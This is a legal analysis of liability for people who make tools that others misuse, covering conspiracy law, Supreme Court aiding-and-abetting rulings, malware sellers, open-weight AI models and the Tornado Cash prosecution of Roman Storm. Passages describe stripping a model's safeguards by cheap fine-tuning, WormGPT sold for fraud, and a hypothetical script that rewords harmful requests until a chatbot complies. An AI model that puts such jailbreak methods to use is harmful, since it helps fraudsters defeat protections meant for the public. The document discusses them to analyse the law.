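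Most cases against toolmakers depend on intent. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, a defendant has the required intent if he actively takes part in a criminal venture that he knew about early enough to have a realistic chance to back out. Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge, as it can in export cases, and the Ninth Circuit has applied that rule to helping with unauthorised access to a company's computers.

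A conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, whether or not they go on to commit it. According to the Ninth Circuit's *11.1 Conspiracy*, the agreement can be unspoken, and jurors may infer it from how people behaved. Under the general conspiracy statute, one member must also take some step to carry out the plan, but that step can be legal in itself, such as renting a server. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Conspiracy Law* gives the maximum sentence under that statute as five years. Conspiracies under other statutes often carry longer sentences.

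Conspiracy charges pose a particular risk to software projects with several developers. Each member of a conspiracy is liable for the foreseeable crimes that the others commit to further the plan, and prosecutors can often use one member's statements, such as a joke in a group chat, against all of them. Quietly leaving the project does not end this liability. A member who wants to withdraw must make that clear to the others or disclose the scheme to the authorities, and even then remains guilty of the original conspiracy. All three of Roman Storm's charges over Tornado Cash were for conspiracy.

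A person does not join a conspiracy merely by knowing that it exists, associating with its members, or unknowingly helping it.

### Knowing that some users will commit crimes

Since 2023 the Supreme Court has ruled in three civil cases that knowing about customers' misuse did not make a company liable for it.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a victim's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google over an Islamic State (ISIS) attack on an Istanbul nightclub. They relied on a 2016 law that lets American victims of international terrorism sue anyone who "aids and abets" an attack by knowingly providing substantial assistance. The companies allegedly knew that ISIS supporters used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and failed to remove those users. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies because they had treated those users like everyone else and had done nothing to encourage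 them.

Their lack of detailed knowledge was not the only reason the companies won. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explains that judges weigh knowledge and assistance together, so weak evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other. A toolmaker who does a great deal for a suspicious customer may therefore be liable on less proof of knowledge.

Lawyers can also disagree about how far the ruling extends. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* suggests that the ruling could define aiding and abetting for any statute that doesn't define the term itself. But Justice Jackson wrote separately to emphasise the ruling's limits, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*.

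In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government accused American gun companies of aiding dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes the Court's opinion at length. The justices had little doubt that such sales took place and that the manufacturers knew about them, but ruled that Mexico had not alleged enough. Because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales, it had to show that the manufacturers' help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Its claim fell short because the manufacturers sold to independent distributors and did not give rogue dealers better terms than honest ones.

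Mexico also complained that the manufacturers had not developed serial numbers that were impossible to file off. The Court answered that federal law did not require this improvement, and that failing to make it did not show that the companies had joined with criminals. A victim might similarly complain that an open model's developer should have made its safeguards harder to remove. After this ruling, that complaint alone would be a poor basis for an aiding-and-abetting claim.

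The opinion contrasts the gun companies with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that lost in the Supreme Court in 1943. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which over a year was at least 300 times as much morphine. It used high-pressure sales methods and gave him discounts on his largest orders, even after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. Morphine had lawful uses, but the pharmacy's dealings with this doctor showed that it wanted his illegal business to succeed.

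The third case, *Cox v. Sony*, concerned an internet provider that kept serving customers whose accounts music companies had repeatedly flagged for illegal downloads. A jury had awarded the companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment against Cox on 25 March 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Under the ruling, a company is liable for contributing to users' copyright infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Two justices agreed with the result but thought the majority should have left room for other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting.

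*Cox* goes further than the other two rulings because Cox had received notices about particular customers. The majority reasoned that Congress usually says so expressly when it wants to make one person liable for another's wrong, and that the Copyright Act does not. Relying on *Cox* in a criminal case would be a mistake, because Congress has expressly imposed that kind of liability in criminal law.

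*Smith & Wesson* is more useful to a criminal defendant, because the Court drew on the general law of aiding and abetting, including criminal cases. But it does not settle what happens when a seller knows about one buyer's plan. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a criminal case, the Court expressly left open whether a gun-shop owner would be guilty if he sold to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the gun would be used. A programmer who writes a fix for a user who has said he plans a break-in is at greater legal risk than that owner, because writing the fix looks more like taking part than an ordinary sale does.

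### Software authors whom courts convicted

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, wrote a remote-access tool called NanoCore, which lets one person control another's computer. Technical support staff use such tools every day. According to Techdirt's *FBI Arrests Creator Of Remote Access Tool* (2017), Huddleston said he had designed it for businesses and small government agencies that were short of money. He told users in writing that "NanoCore does not permit illegal use" and cancelled the licences of some who boasted about breaking the law.

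But he sold NanoCore on HackForums, where many members were looking for easy hacking tools. Prosecutors named the forum eight times in a 14-page indictment. The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One* quotes the law professor James Grimmelmann saying that dual-use cases typically require "a pretty clear intent to promote the criminal use".

The journalist Brian Krebs argued on his blog, Krebs on Security (2017), that the press had overlooked the more damaging evidence, which concerned Huddleston's other product, Net Seal. Other developers used this licensing program to sell their software and stop people from copying it. One of them, Zachary Shames, used it to sell a program that secretly recorded what people typed. Prosecutors said that Shames had paid Huddleston at least a thousand times and that Shames's 3,000 customers had broken into 16,000 computers. Prosecutors could therefore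 point to a specific customer with a criminal product, much like the doctor who bought from Direct Sales.

Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions. He admitted that he intended people to use his products maliciously, according to the Justice Department's *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2017). He was sentenced to 33 months in prison in February 2018. NanoCore users infected or tried to infect more than 100,000 computers, according to the Justice Department's *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018).

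Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs ran a service called Scan4You from Latvia. Users uploaded a file to find out which antivirus programs would detect it. Legitimate scanning services do the same thing, but they share suspicious files with antivirus companies, which then learn to block them. Scan4You promised not to share files. A business with confidential files might also want that promise, so the promise alone could not prove criminal intent. But at Bondars's trial in 2018, prosecutors linked the service to very large crimes, including the theft of about 40 million card numbers from an American retailer. Martisevs pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Bondars, the only one of the four men in these three cases to go to trial, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years.

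Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, became famous in May 2017 for stopping WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that had disrupted British hospitals. Three months later, the FBI arrested him in Las Vegas over programs he had written before he went into security, including Kronos, which stole online banking passwords. In his *Plea Agreement* (2019), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, he admitted two of the ten counts against him, one for conspiracy and one for advertising an interception device. The judge gave him no further time in custody, probably partly because of his later security work.

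| Evidence | Huddleston | Scan4You | Hutchins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where and how they sold it | Mainly on HackForums | As anonymous scanning | Through a partner, on criminal forums |
| Payment | Sales of NanoCore; fees from Net Seal users | Fees for scans | A share of his partner's sales |
| Help for users | Ran the licensing for Shames's program | Technical support; a way for other programs to submit files automatically | Wrote the code that his partner sold |
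| Messages | Group chats cited by prosecutors | Promises not to share files | Chats with his partner; a recorded call from jail about his past malware |
| Features | Could secretly turn on a victim's webcam | Kept samples from antivirus companies | Captured banking passwords |
| Outcome | Guilty plea; 33 months | Bondars: jury conviction, 14 years. Martisevs: guilty plea | Guilty plea; time already served |

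Because Huddleston pleaded guilty, no court decided how much his choice of forum or his warnings should count. Before the plea, Mark Rumold, a lawyer at EFF, told Krebs on Security that no precise set of facts marks the point where the lawful sale of a tool becomes a criminal conspiracy. He also thought the government might have trouble winning at trial.

Still, the warnings were weak evidence of good faith, since Huddleston kept selling on HackForums. Allison Nixon, a security researcher who studied the forum, said he had a financial reason to play ignorant, because the business would have earned much less on a forum with fewer criminals. The developer of LuminosityLink, a similar tool sold on HackForums, also called his product a legitimate aid for system administrators. He later admitted he had known that many customers were using it to control computers without permission, and his advertising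 had stressed that buyers could install it without the victim noticing.

Huddleston complained of a double standard, because criminals also use commercial tools such as TeamViewer, but the FBI does not raid the companies that make them. One possible answer from the table is that TeamViewer's makers do not depend on sales to hackers or run the licensing for another seller's spyware. But this answer relies on several pieces of evidence together. Prosecutors would have a much harder case with only one, such as an advertisement in a disreputable place.

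### Open weights after someone removes the safeguards

A developer who publishes a model's weights can be fairly sure that somebody will remove the safeguards, because further training can do this cheaply. In 2021 the research group EleutherAI published an open model called GPT-J. Two years later someone used HackForums to sell WormGPT, a chatbot that was reportedly based on GPT-J and could write convincing fraudulent emails. WormGPT's seller resembles Huddleston, since he promoted the criminal use, charged for it and chose a forum full of likely customers. EleutherAI had released GPT-J to everyone and had no part in the sale. Under the reasoning in *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, it would be very hard to treat that release as aiding the fraud.

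Publishing a version of a model with the safeguards removed is an intermediate case. Researchers need such models to study how safeguards work, and novelists may want them for writing violent scenes. Removing the safeguards therefore does not prove criminal intent, but a model card that recommends the model for fraud could be strong evidence of it.

Civil claims are a more realistic risk for open-weight developers, because negligence claims do not require proof that the developer wanted anyone to commit a crime. The claimant has to show that the developer owed a duty of care and caused foreseeable harm by failing to take reasonable care. As The Volokh Conspiracy notes, Mexico had to allege aiding and abetting in its suit against gun companies because a federal statute protects gun manufacturers from ordinary negligence claims. No such statute protects people who publish AI models.

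A negligence claim over open weights would still face serious obstacles. Courts are often reluctant to make one person responsible for protecting strangers from another's crime. The claimant would also have to show that the model made a difference, which is difficult if the criminal could have used a different one. But a developer's own safety tests could help prove that the harm was foreseeable. If a laboratory reported that a few hours of training removed its model's safeguards, it would struggle to argue later that nobody could have expected someone to remove them. This gives developers a reason not to run the test, although a court might treat the failure to test as negligence too.

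Product liability focuses on whether a product was defective. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. She also let the family pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The component theory could matter to open-weight developers, because other companies build products on their models. But the parties settled in early 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. A developer could argue that free weights are not a commercial product, or that whoever removed the safeguards had substantially modified the model. The second argument is weaker if the modification was predictable. A licence that disclaims all liability offers little protection from claims by an injured stranger, who never agreed to it.

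European Union law is clearer about free software. The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a model for other researchers has a good chance of qualifying for this exclusion, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers to a paid service may not.

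### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation of OpenAI and then expanded it to consider criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). He also sued the company on 1 June 2026. In late September he asked the judge in that civil case to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). At that point he was still investigating possible criminal charges.

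In a criminal case against OpenAI, the court would have to decide whose intent counts. American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes that its officers, employees and agents commit at least partly for its benefit. If a chatbot advises someone planning an attack, the company's employees may not have known about the conversation. Prosecutors could try to show that employees saw warnings and ignored them, or argue that the chatbot was the company's agent. The second argument would be new, and it is hard to see how a jury would find that a chatbot wanted a crime to succeed.

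Uthmeier seems to want a more secure basis for charges, one that avoids this difficulty. On 8 September he proposed criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). He said companies must answer for how they design and control the technology and how people use it. The proposal does not prove that existing law is inadequate.

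Prosecutors can ask what OpenAI learned from users' conversations, but a publisher of weights never sees those conversations. That difference would matter less under a law that made companies criminally liable for a chatbot's acts without proof of intent. Open-weight developers would then need to know whether liability falls on the company that trained the model or the one that runs it.

### Duties that do not depend on intent

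Several AI statutes require developers to publish information or manage risks even if no one misuses the model. None of the main statutes bans open weights.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Publishing the weights counts as deployment, because the statute's definition includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. The developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. They face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

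New York's RAISE Act, amended to resemble the California law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Reporting is harder for developers who have published a model's weights, because they may first learn of an incident from the news.

The EU's AI Act affects a larger number of open models. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a genuinely open licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. Providers of these models must also test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks,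 protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would be above the European threshold and below the American ones.

A researcher who fine-tunes someone else's model does not usually take on all these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less. The AI Act therefore puts most of the burden on the laboratory that trained the model, even though it may have no contact with the person who makes the version criminals use.

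### Offences defined by a tool's purpose

Some offences apply to making or supplying a tool, so prosecutors do not need to prove that anyone used it for a crime. Hutchins admitted one of these. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, prosecutors would have had to prove that he intentionally spread an advertisement for a device, and knew or had reason to know that its design made it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. "Had reason to know" is a lower standard than the intent needed for aiding and abetting. The trial judge rejected his lawyers' argument that software was not a "device", and the plea agreement barred him from raising the point on appeal.

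British law has a broader offence. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a tool believing that it is likely to be used for certain computer offences. Read literally, this could cover the author of a popular security program who expects some misuse, and much depends on prosecutors' discretion. Germany has a similar ban on preparing computer crimes with programs made for that purpose, but its Constitutional Court read the ban narrowly in 2009. The author must have intended the program for crime and shown that intent outwardly, for example in its design or marketing. A program is not illegal merely because criminals could use it.

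Britain's Crime and Policing legislation, introduced in 2025, applies this approach to AI. It criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a tool made or adapted for creating sexual abuse images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition of a tool covers electronic information, so it can include a set of model weights. The offence covers an image generator trained specifically to produce such images, even if nobody has run it yet, but does not cover an ordinary image generator just because somebody could misuse it.

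Offences of this kind make safety testing legally risky. The most direct way to find out whether a model can produce illegal images is to try, but a tester who succeeds has created one, and good motives are not a general defence. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI companies and child-protection organisations to carry out such tests under strict conditions. An academic who wanted to investigate a suspicious model found online would still need authorisation first, even when working alone, and a university's ethics approval may not be a substitute.

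### One test suite, two releases

A two-person company has built a safety tool that contains 3,000 harmful requests and a script. The script sends each request to a chatbot and keeps rewording it until the chatbot answers. The company could release the same files in two ways.

| | With a paper and neutral documentation | With marketing to attackers and paid support |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | A public code repository | A chat group where people trade stolen accounts |
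| Description | Measures how often safeguards fail | Gets any chatbot to write phishing pages |
| Price | Free | $200 a month, with discounts for people who send the most phishing emails |
| Support | Answers to public bug reports | Private help when a customer's fraud stops working |
| Knowledge of users | Some of them will probably misuse it | One customer is targeting a particular bank |
| Newly found weaknesses | Reported to the model's developer before publication | Kept secret so that they go on working |

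In the first release, the company knows about as much as the gun manufacturers did. It has not given any criminal special treatment, and its failure to vet everyone who downloads the files is an omission. Prosecutors could point out that the tool defeats safeguards, but it has to do this to measure them. They would have trouble proving aiding and abetting without other evidence, such as private messages in which the founders discussed the tool's real customers.

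In the second scenario, suppose the customer's fraud stops working and the company sends a fix, knowing which bank he is targeting. If the fraud then goes ahead, the company has knowingly helped with the crime before it was complete. The discounts resemble Direct Sales's special offers to its largest morphine buyer, and the secrecy resembles Scan4You's. If the police step in before anyone loses money, prosecutors could still charge conspiracy, provided they can prove that the company and the customer agreed on the fraud. The company could also face a civil suit. Microsoft has already brought one over software that bypasses its models' safeguards.

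The $200 fee proves little by itself, because reputable security companies also charge for tools and support. A free release isn't necessarily safe either, because a volunteer who helps a fraudster out of curiosity or for status can have the same intent as someone who does it for money. The fee matters in the second release because the company earns more when its customers commit more fraud.

Even the company that published a paper could later lose its strong legal position. A reader might email that the script no longer works on a bank's chatbot, and that he needs it by tonight to get into customers' accounts. If the founders send him a patch, the neutral documentation will not help them much. They should refuse, keep a record of the exchange and take legal advice on whether to warn the bank. They could still fix the script for everyone as part of ordinary maintenance, but a public fix an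 hour after that email would be much harder to explain than one they had already planned.

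## Roman Storm's trial: publishing code or running a money business

The founders of Tornado Cash published their mixer's code and kept running and improving parts of the project after they learned that thieves were using it. American prosecutors argued that Roman Storm and his co-founders, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, ran a business that moved stolen money. They did not charge Storm for publishing the code itself. Semenov is still wanted in the United States, and a Dutch court tried Pertsev. Whether it is fair to call the project a business depends largely on what the three men still controlled.

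### How Tornado Cash worked

Ethereum keeps a public record of every payment, so anyone who learns who owns an address can see what it has received and spent. Tornado Cash mixed users' coins in pools, which hid the link between deposits and withdrawals.

Each pool was a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that carries out transactions automatically. A pool accepted deposits of one fixed size, such as 1 or 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), so nobody could match a withdrawal to a deposit by its amount.

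When a user made a deposit, their computer picked two long random numbers, *k* and *s*, and combined them into a fingerprint, *C* = *H*(*k*, *s*). *H* is a hash function, which is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. The user sent the coins and *C* to the pool, which added *C* to a public list. The user kept *k* and *s* secret.

To withdraw the coins to a new address, the user had to show that one of the deposits was theirs without showing which. Their computer calculated a second fingerprint, *N* = *H*(*k*), and a zero-knowledge proof, which is a short piece of data that lets a checker verify a statement without learning anything else. The proof showed that the user knew two numbers whose joint fingerprint was on the list, and that *N* was the fingerprint of the first. The pool checked the proof, paid out the coins and recorded *N*. A second attempt to withdraw the same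 deposit would produce the same *N*, so the pool would reject it. Outsiders could see every *C* and every *N* but could not tell which *C* matched which *N*.

The proof hid a user only among the pool's other users. If ten people had made deposits, an observer had a one-in-ten chance of guessing the right one. Each new deposit therefore improved the privacy of everyone already in the pool, including thieves.

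At first the founders could replace the program that checked the proofs. They gave up that power in May 2020, and after that nobody could change the pools, block a user or freeze a deposit. The founders never had custody of the coins, because only someone who knew a deposit's secret numbers could withdraw it.

The website created the secret numbers and the proofs, and sent users' requests to the pools. A skilled user could reach the pools without it. The founders designed the site and paid for services that kept it running, including Infura, which connected it to Ethereum.

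Relayers submitted withdrawals for users and paid the Ethereum transaction fee, keeping a small part of the coins. This helped users because a new address has no money for the fee, and sending some from the old address would publicly link the two. Relayers were independent, but they could not redirect the money because the proof fixed the recipient's address. The founders helped set the rules for listing relayers on the website. In March 2022 the project introduced a registry that required relayers to lock up TORN, the project's own token.

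TORN holders voted on changes to the adjustable parts of the system. The founders had a large allocation of the token, which gave them influence over those votes and a profit if its price rose.

| Part | What it did | What the founders still controlled in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Pools and proof checker | Held deposits and paid out withdrawals | Nothing |
| Website | Gave most users access to the pools | Its design, and whether it screened users |
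| Infura connection | Linked the website to Ethereum | Whether to keep paying for it |
| Relayers | Paid the fees for withdrawals | Influence over the rules for listing them |
| TORN | Gave holders votes and a financial interest | Their own tokens and votes |

### The three charges

In August 2023 prosecutors charged Storm with three conspiracies. The first was conspiracy to launder money, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors had to prove that Storm agreed to carry out financial transactions with money he knew came from crime, and that he knew the transactions were designed to conceal details such as the money's source or owner. Before trial, Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to dismiss the charge, arguing that money laundering requires a transaction with a financial institution and that the government had not identified one (DLA Piper, 2024). Failla let the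 charge go to the jury.

The second count rested on section 1960, which makes it a crime to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. A business can break that law in three ways:

- under (b)(1)(A), by operating without a licence that a state requires;
- under (b)(1)(B), by failing to follow the federal rules on registering with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN);
- under (b)(1)(C), by transmitting money that the defendant knows came from a crime or is meant to support one.

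Prosecutors first accused Storm under both (B) and (C). They dropped (B) in May 2025, two months before the trial, but kept the allegation that he knew Tornado Cash was transmitting criminal money, according to Axios' *Tornado Cash developer prosecution proceeds* (2025). Because the charge was conspiracy to violate section 1960, the maximum sentence was five years.

The third count concerned the Lazarus Group, North Korean hackers sanctioned by the Treasury. Prosecutors had to prove that Storm wilfully agreed to provide the group with a prohibited service. The sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", and Storm argued that this covered his software. Judge Failla rejected the argument, relying on Treasury regulations that define the exemption more narrowly.

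Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* argues that Judge Failla was inconsistent. On money transmission she looked only at the statute and set the regulations aside, while on sanctions she did the reverse, and both choices hurt Storm. Coin Center had filed a brief supporting Storm, but the inconsistency is real. Failla gave her reasons in a conference call without a full written opinion, so it is hard to tell whether she had a good explanation for it. Even so, a broader exemption for information might not have covered everything in the charge, since Storm and his partners also ran a website that sanctioned users could use.

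### The evidence on intent

According to Mayer Brown, the prosecution and defense apparently agreed that Storm had not laundered money himself, that he had learned criminals were using Tornado Cash, and that other people used it lawfully. They disagreed about whether he willingly took part in the crimes.

Prosecutors said Storm knew that the proceeds of many thefts, worth more than $1 billion in all, had gone through the mixer. The most damaging example was the Ronin hack of March 2022, in which the Lazarus Group stole about $600 million from a network used by players of the game Axie Infinity. The stolen money kept flowing into the mixer after the FBI had publicly named the thieves. Earlier, a lawyer for the exchange BitMart had asked the Tornado Cash team to help recover money after a theft of roughly $200 million. The team replied that it could not recover the coins, which the defence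 said was true.

On control, the government treated the pools, website and relayers as one service. When Storm's lawyer Brian Klein argued at a later hearing that the website was not essential, Failla asked whether it was the main way people used Tornado Cash. Klein answered that the website did not transfer any funds. The founders could have made laundering less convenient by closing the website, but they could not have stopped a determined thief from using the pools.

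The founders charged no fee for transmitting funds, and Storm had cited this in 2024 as a reason to dismiss the section 1960 count. Prosecutors answered that he made his money through the TORN token. They argued that the relayer registry of March 2022 made the mixer more useful, which raised demand for TORN and increased the founders' profits. Klein told the judge that Storm had not earned money from Tornado Cash. Prosecutors said the founders cashed out $12 million, which is hard to reconcile with Klein's statement unless selling a project's tokens doesn't count as earning money from it.

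The most difficult evidence concerned features the founders had not added. They had put a screening tool from the analysis firm Chainalysis on the website to block sanctioned addresses. Prosecutors called it "window dressing", and a thief could get around it by moving the coins to a clean address first. A government witness, Philip Werlau, testified that Storm could have made users of the website register, or kept a database connecting deposits to withdrawals.

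L33tz reports in *Roman Storm Files Motion For Acquittal On All Counts* that the defence replied that criminals could have avoided a registry by going straight to the pools. The registry would have turned Tornado Cash into a different product, because a mixer is meant to ensure that nobody has that record. Before the trial, Failla noted that Storm had no legal duty to identify his users, and said she was "troubled by the idea of him being convicted" for omitting something the law did not require.

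Omitting a safeguard can still be evidence of intent, even if it isn't a crime. If Storm had rejected an effective safeguard that was easy to add because it would drive away thieves, the jury could reasonably have held that against him. But his failure to adopt Werlau's suggestions was weak evidence of intent, because one would have done little to stop thieves and the other would have ended privacy for everyone.

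### The verdict of August 2025

After a four-week trial and several days of deliberation, the jury convicted Storm on the section 1960 count and could not agree on the other two. Mayer Brown infers that jurors were not persuaded by his argument that he had no control over who used the mixer. That may be true, but the jurors gave no reasons, and Failla had already ruled that the law did not require control.

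The differences between the charges are another possible explanation. To convict Storm under section 1960, jurors only had to find that he agreed to run a money transmitting business and knew it was transmitting criminal money. The money laundering charge also required that the transactions be designed to conceal something about that money, and the sanctions charge required that he agree to serve a forbidden customer. Jurors could have all believed that he knew about the thieves but disagreed about whether he had agreed to help them.

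### Money transmission without custody

Section 1960 defines money transmitting to include "transferring funds on behalf of the public by any and all means". The definition does not state that a business must hold the money first, as a bank or Western Union does, although people in the cryptocurrency industry had assumed this was required. Before the trial, prosecutors compared transferring money without holding it to the way a frying pan transfers heat from the stove to the food without controlling it.

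Judge Failla agreed with the prosecutors in September 2024. L33tz's *Failla* quotes her ruling that "a control requirement is not in the statute" and that she would not add one. On that view, Storm could be part of a business that transferred money even though he could never spend that money himself.

The defence relied on FinCEN's 2019 guidance on how its registration rules apply to cryptocurrency. FinCEN classified people who provide an anonymising service as money transmitters, but not those who only supply anonymising software. For wallets, it also considered whether the provider had "total independent control" over the customer's money. Tornado Cash's founders had no control over deposits, so Coin Center and many developers concluded that the founders did not need to register.

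Two senior FinCEN employees took a similar view of Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin wallet whose users kept their own keys. In August 2023 they told prosecutors that it probably did not count as a money services business. The defence learned of this in 2025 and argued that it supported Storm's belief that he was acting lawfully. L33tz, citing notes of a conference call, reports that Failla was not sure the two employees' views mattered. The prosecutors said they had never asked FinCEN about Tornado Cash.

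Part of the guidance could help the prosecution. In a passage on decentralised applications, FinCEN wrote that its rules on money transmission can apply to software that accepts and transmits value, much as they apply to a cryptocurrency cash machine. A prosecutor could say that the pools did this. The defence could answer that a cash machine has an owner who can open it and that the pools had none.

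Much of this became less relevant when the government dropped the registration theory, because FinCEN's guidance explains who must register, while (b)(1)(C) covers moving criminal money. Coin Center had itself accepted in 2024 that the (C) charge might survive without the regulations, but predicted it would be harder to prove because it depends on the defendant's state of mind.

Storm's lawyers also argue that, because (C) begins with the word "otherwise", it applies only to a business that has registered and then moves dirty money. Prosecutors read it as an independent ban. They told Failla that no licence exists for moving criminal proceeds, so the jury did not need to hear about licensing. Their reading makes the statute's title misleading. It also limits the value of the usual advice to mixer developers to find out whether they need a licence, because a licence would not have been a defence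 to the theory on which the jury convicted Storm.

The federal appeals court that covers New York has since read the law broadly, ruling that exchanging bitcoin for cash in person may be money transmitting (Harris 2026, *Second Circuit Affirms Broad Interpretation Of Federal Money Transmitter Laws*). The ruling binds Failla, but it does not settle whether a developer without custody of the money is a transmitter, because someone who exchanges bitcoin for cash handles the money himself.

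### The acquittal motion and the retrial

Storm asked Failla to acquit him on all three counts. A judge can do this only if no rational juror could have convicted, even when the judge reads the evidence in the way most favourable to the government. Failla had said shortly after the verdict that the conviction's stability was "very much in play" and that the section 1960 count raised perhaps the most interesting legal issues, in remarks quoted in DeFi Education Fund's *Rule 29 and Rule 33 Motions*.

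Judge Failla heard arguments for more than three hours on 9 April 2026. According to DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*, she asked the prosecutor Ben Arad whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and he said no. She then asked about merely maintaining it. When Arad appeared to say that this was a crime because honest users' money in the pools helped to hide stolen money, Failla told him he had been doing better before he started talking.

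Arad was right about how a mixer works. But if every improvement for honest users counts as help for thieves, the founders' only lawful choice after the first known theft was to abandon the project. Arad said Storm could have walked away or made the service "less hospitable" to criminals. Baydakova reports in *No Acquittal For Storm Today* that Failla asked whether the government thought the founders had designed the relayer update to help criminals or that it had merely had that effect. Failla doubted there was evidence that they had designed it for that purpose.

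Keri Axel, another of Storm's lawyers, cited an old case about a vendor who sold sugar to an illegal distillery. She said the vendor knew what the sugar was for but was not a conspirator, because the vendor had no stake in the distillery. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in 1943, when it ruled against the morphine seller Direct Sales and distinguished sugar, which anyone could freely sell, from a tightly restricted drug. Software like Storm's is closer to sugar in that respect. The government could still argue that TORN gave him a stake, though in the mixer's popularity rather than in any particular theft.

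Prosecutors also told Failla that the Supreme Court's ruling for the internet provider Cox was "inapposite" because Storm's conduct was nothing like Cox's, according to Inner City Press (2026).

Storm's free-speech argument got little attention. Before the trial, Failla ruled that what code does is not speech, relying on the Second Circuit's 2001 decision against Eric Corley. Coin Center says that decision is no longer good law because, in a later case about data on doctors' prescriptions, the same court and the Supreme Court protected the information without asking whether it was functional. But Coin Center concedes that neither court expressly overruled the Corley decision. A trial judge in New York therefore has good reason to keep following it.

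Much of the hearing concerned venue, the rule that the government must try a defendant in a district where at least part of the crime took place. Storm lived in Washington state, and none of the founders was based in New York. For a conspiracy, it is enough that a member did something there to further the plan. The government offered several links:

- An investor in the founders' company exchanged messages with Storm while in New York. The defence said that his phone was outside Manhattan about half the time during one exchange, and that the messages did not further any crime.
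- A hacker in New York used the Tornado Cash website. He was putting money into a new wallet before his attack, not laundering the proceeds.
- BitMart's lawyer contacted the team from New York.
- Infura banked in Manhattan. The defence said that the founders had paid in cryptocurrency or to an account in Buffalo, which is in another district.

These links are weak, and jurors asked about venue during their deliberations. Winning on venue might not free Storm permanently, because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that the government may retry a defendant it first tried in the wrong place.

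Failla first scheduled a retrial on the two deadlocked counts for October 2026, depending on her ruling on the acquittal motion. In August she moved it to 26 April 2027 because the motion was still pending, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). In October the government cited the new appeal ruling on Bitcoin Fog to support its case. By early December 2026, no decision on the motion had been reported and Storm had not been sentenced.

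### Samourai Wallet and Bitcoin Fog

Roman Sterlingov's Bitcoin Fog was a custodial mixer, meaning users handed their coins over to it. The IRS's *Bitcoin Fog operator sentenced for money laundering conspiracy* (2024) calls it the longest-running mixer on the darknet, a part of the internet that people reach with anonymity software. Bitcoin Fog ran from 2011 to 2021. The Rage reports that it processed nearly $336 million in bitcoin, including $78 million connected to darknet markets. A jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024 of money-laundering conspiracy and money-transmission offences, and the judge sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison.

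The appeal court in Washington upheld the Bitcoin Fog conviction on 25 September 2026. Its ruling on venue may encourage the prosecutors in Storm's case. But the decision does not bind a judge in New York, and it helps little on the question of custody, because Bitcoin Fog held its customers' money.

Samourai Wallet is a closer comparison. Its users kept their own keys, as Tornado Cash's did, but the company ran a server that arranged for several users to combine their bitcoin payments in a single transaction. That service depended on the server. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Superseding Indictment* accused Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill of developing, marketing and operating a mixer that had earned them millions of dollars in fees.

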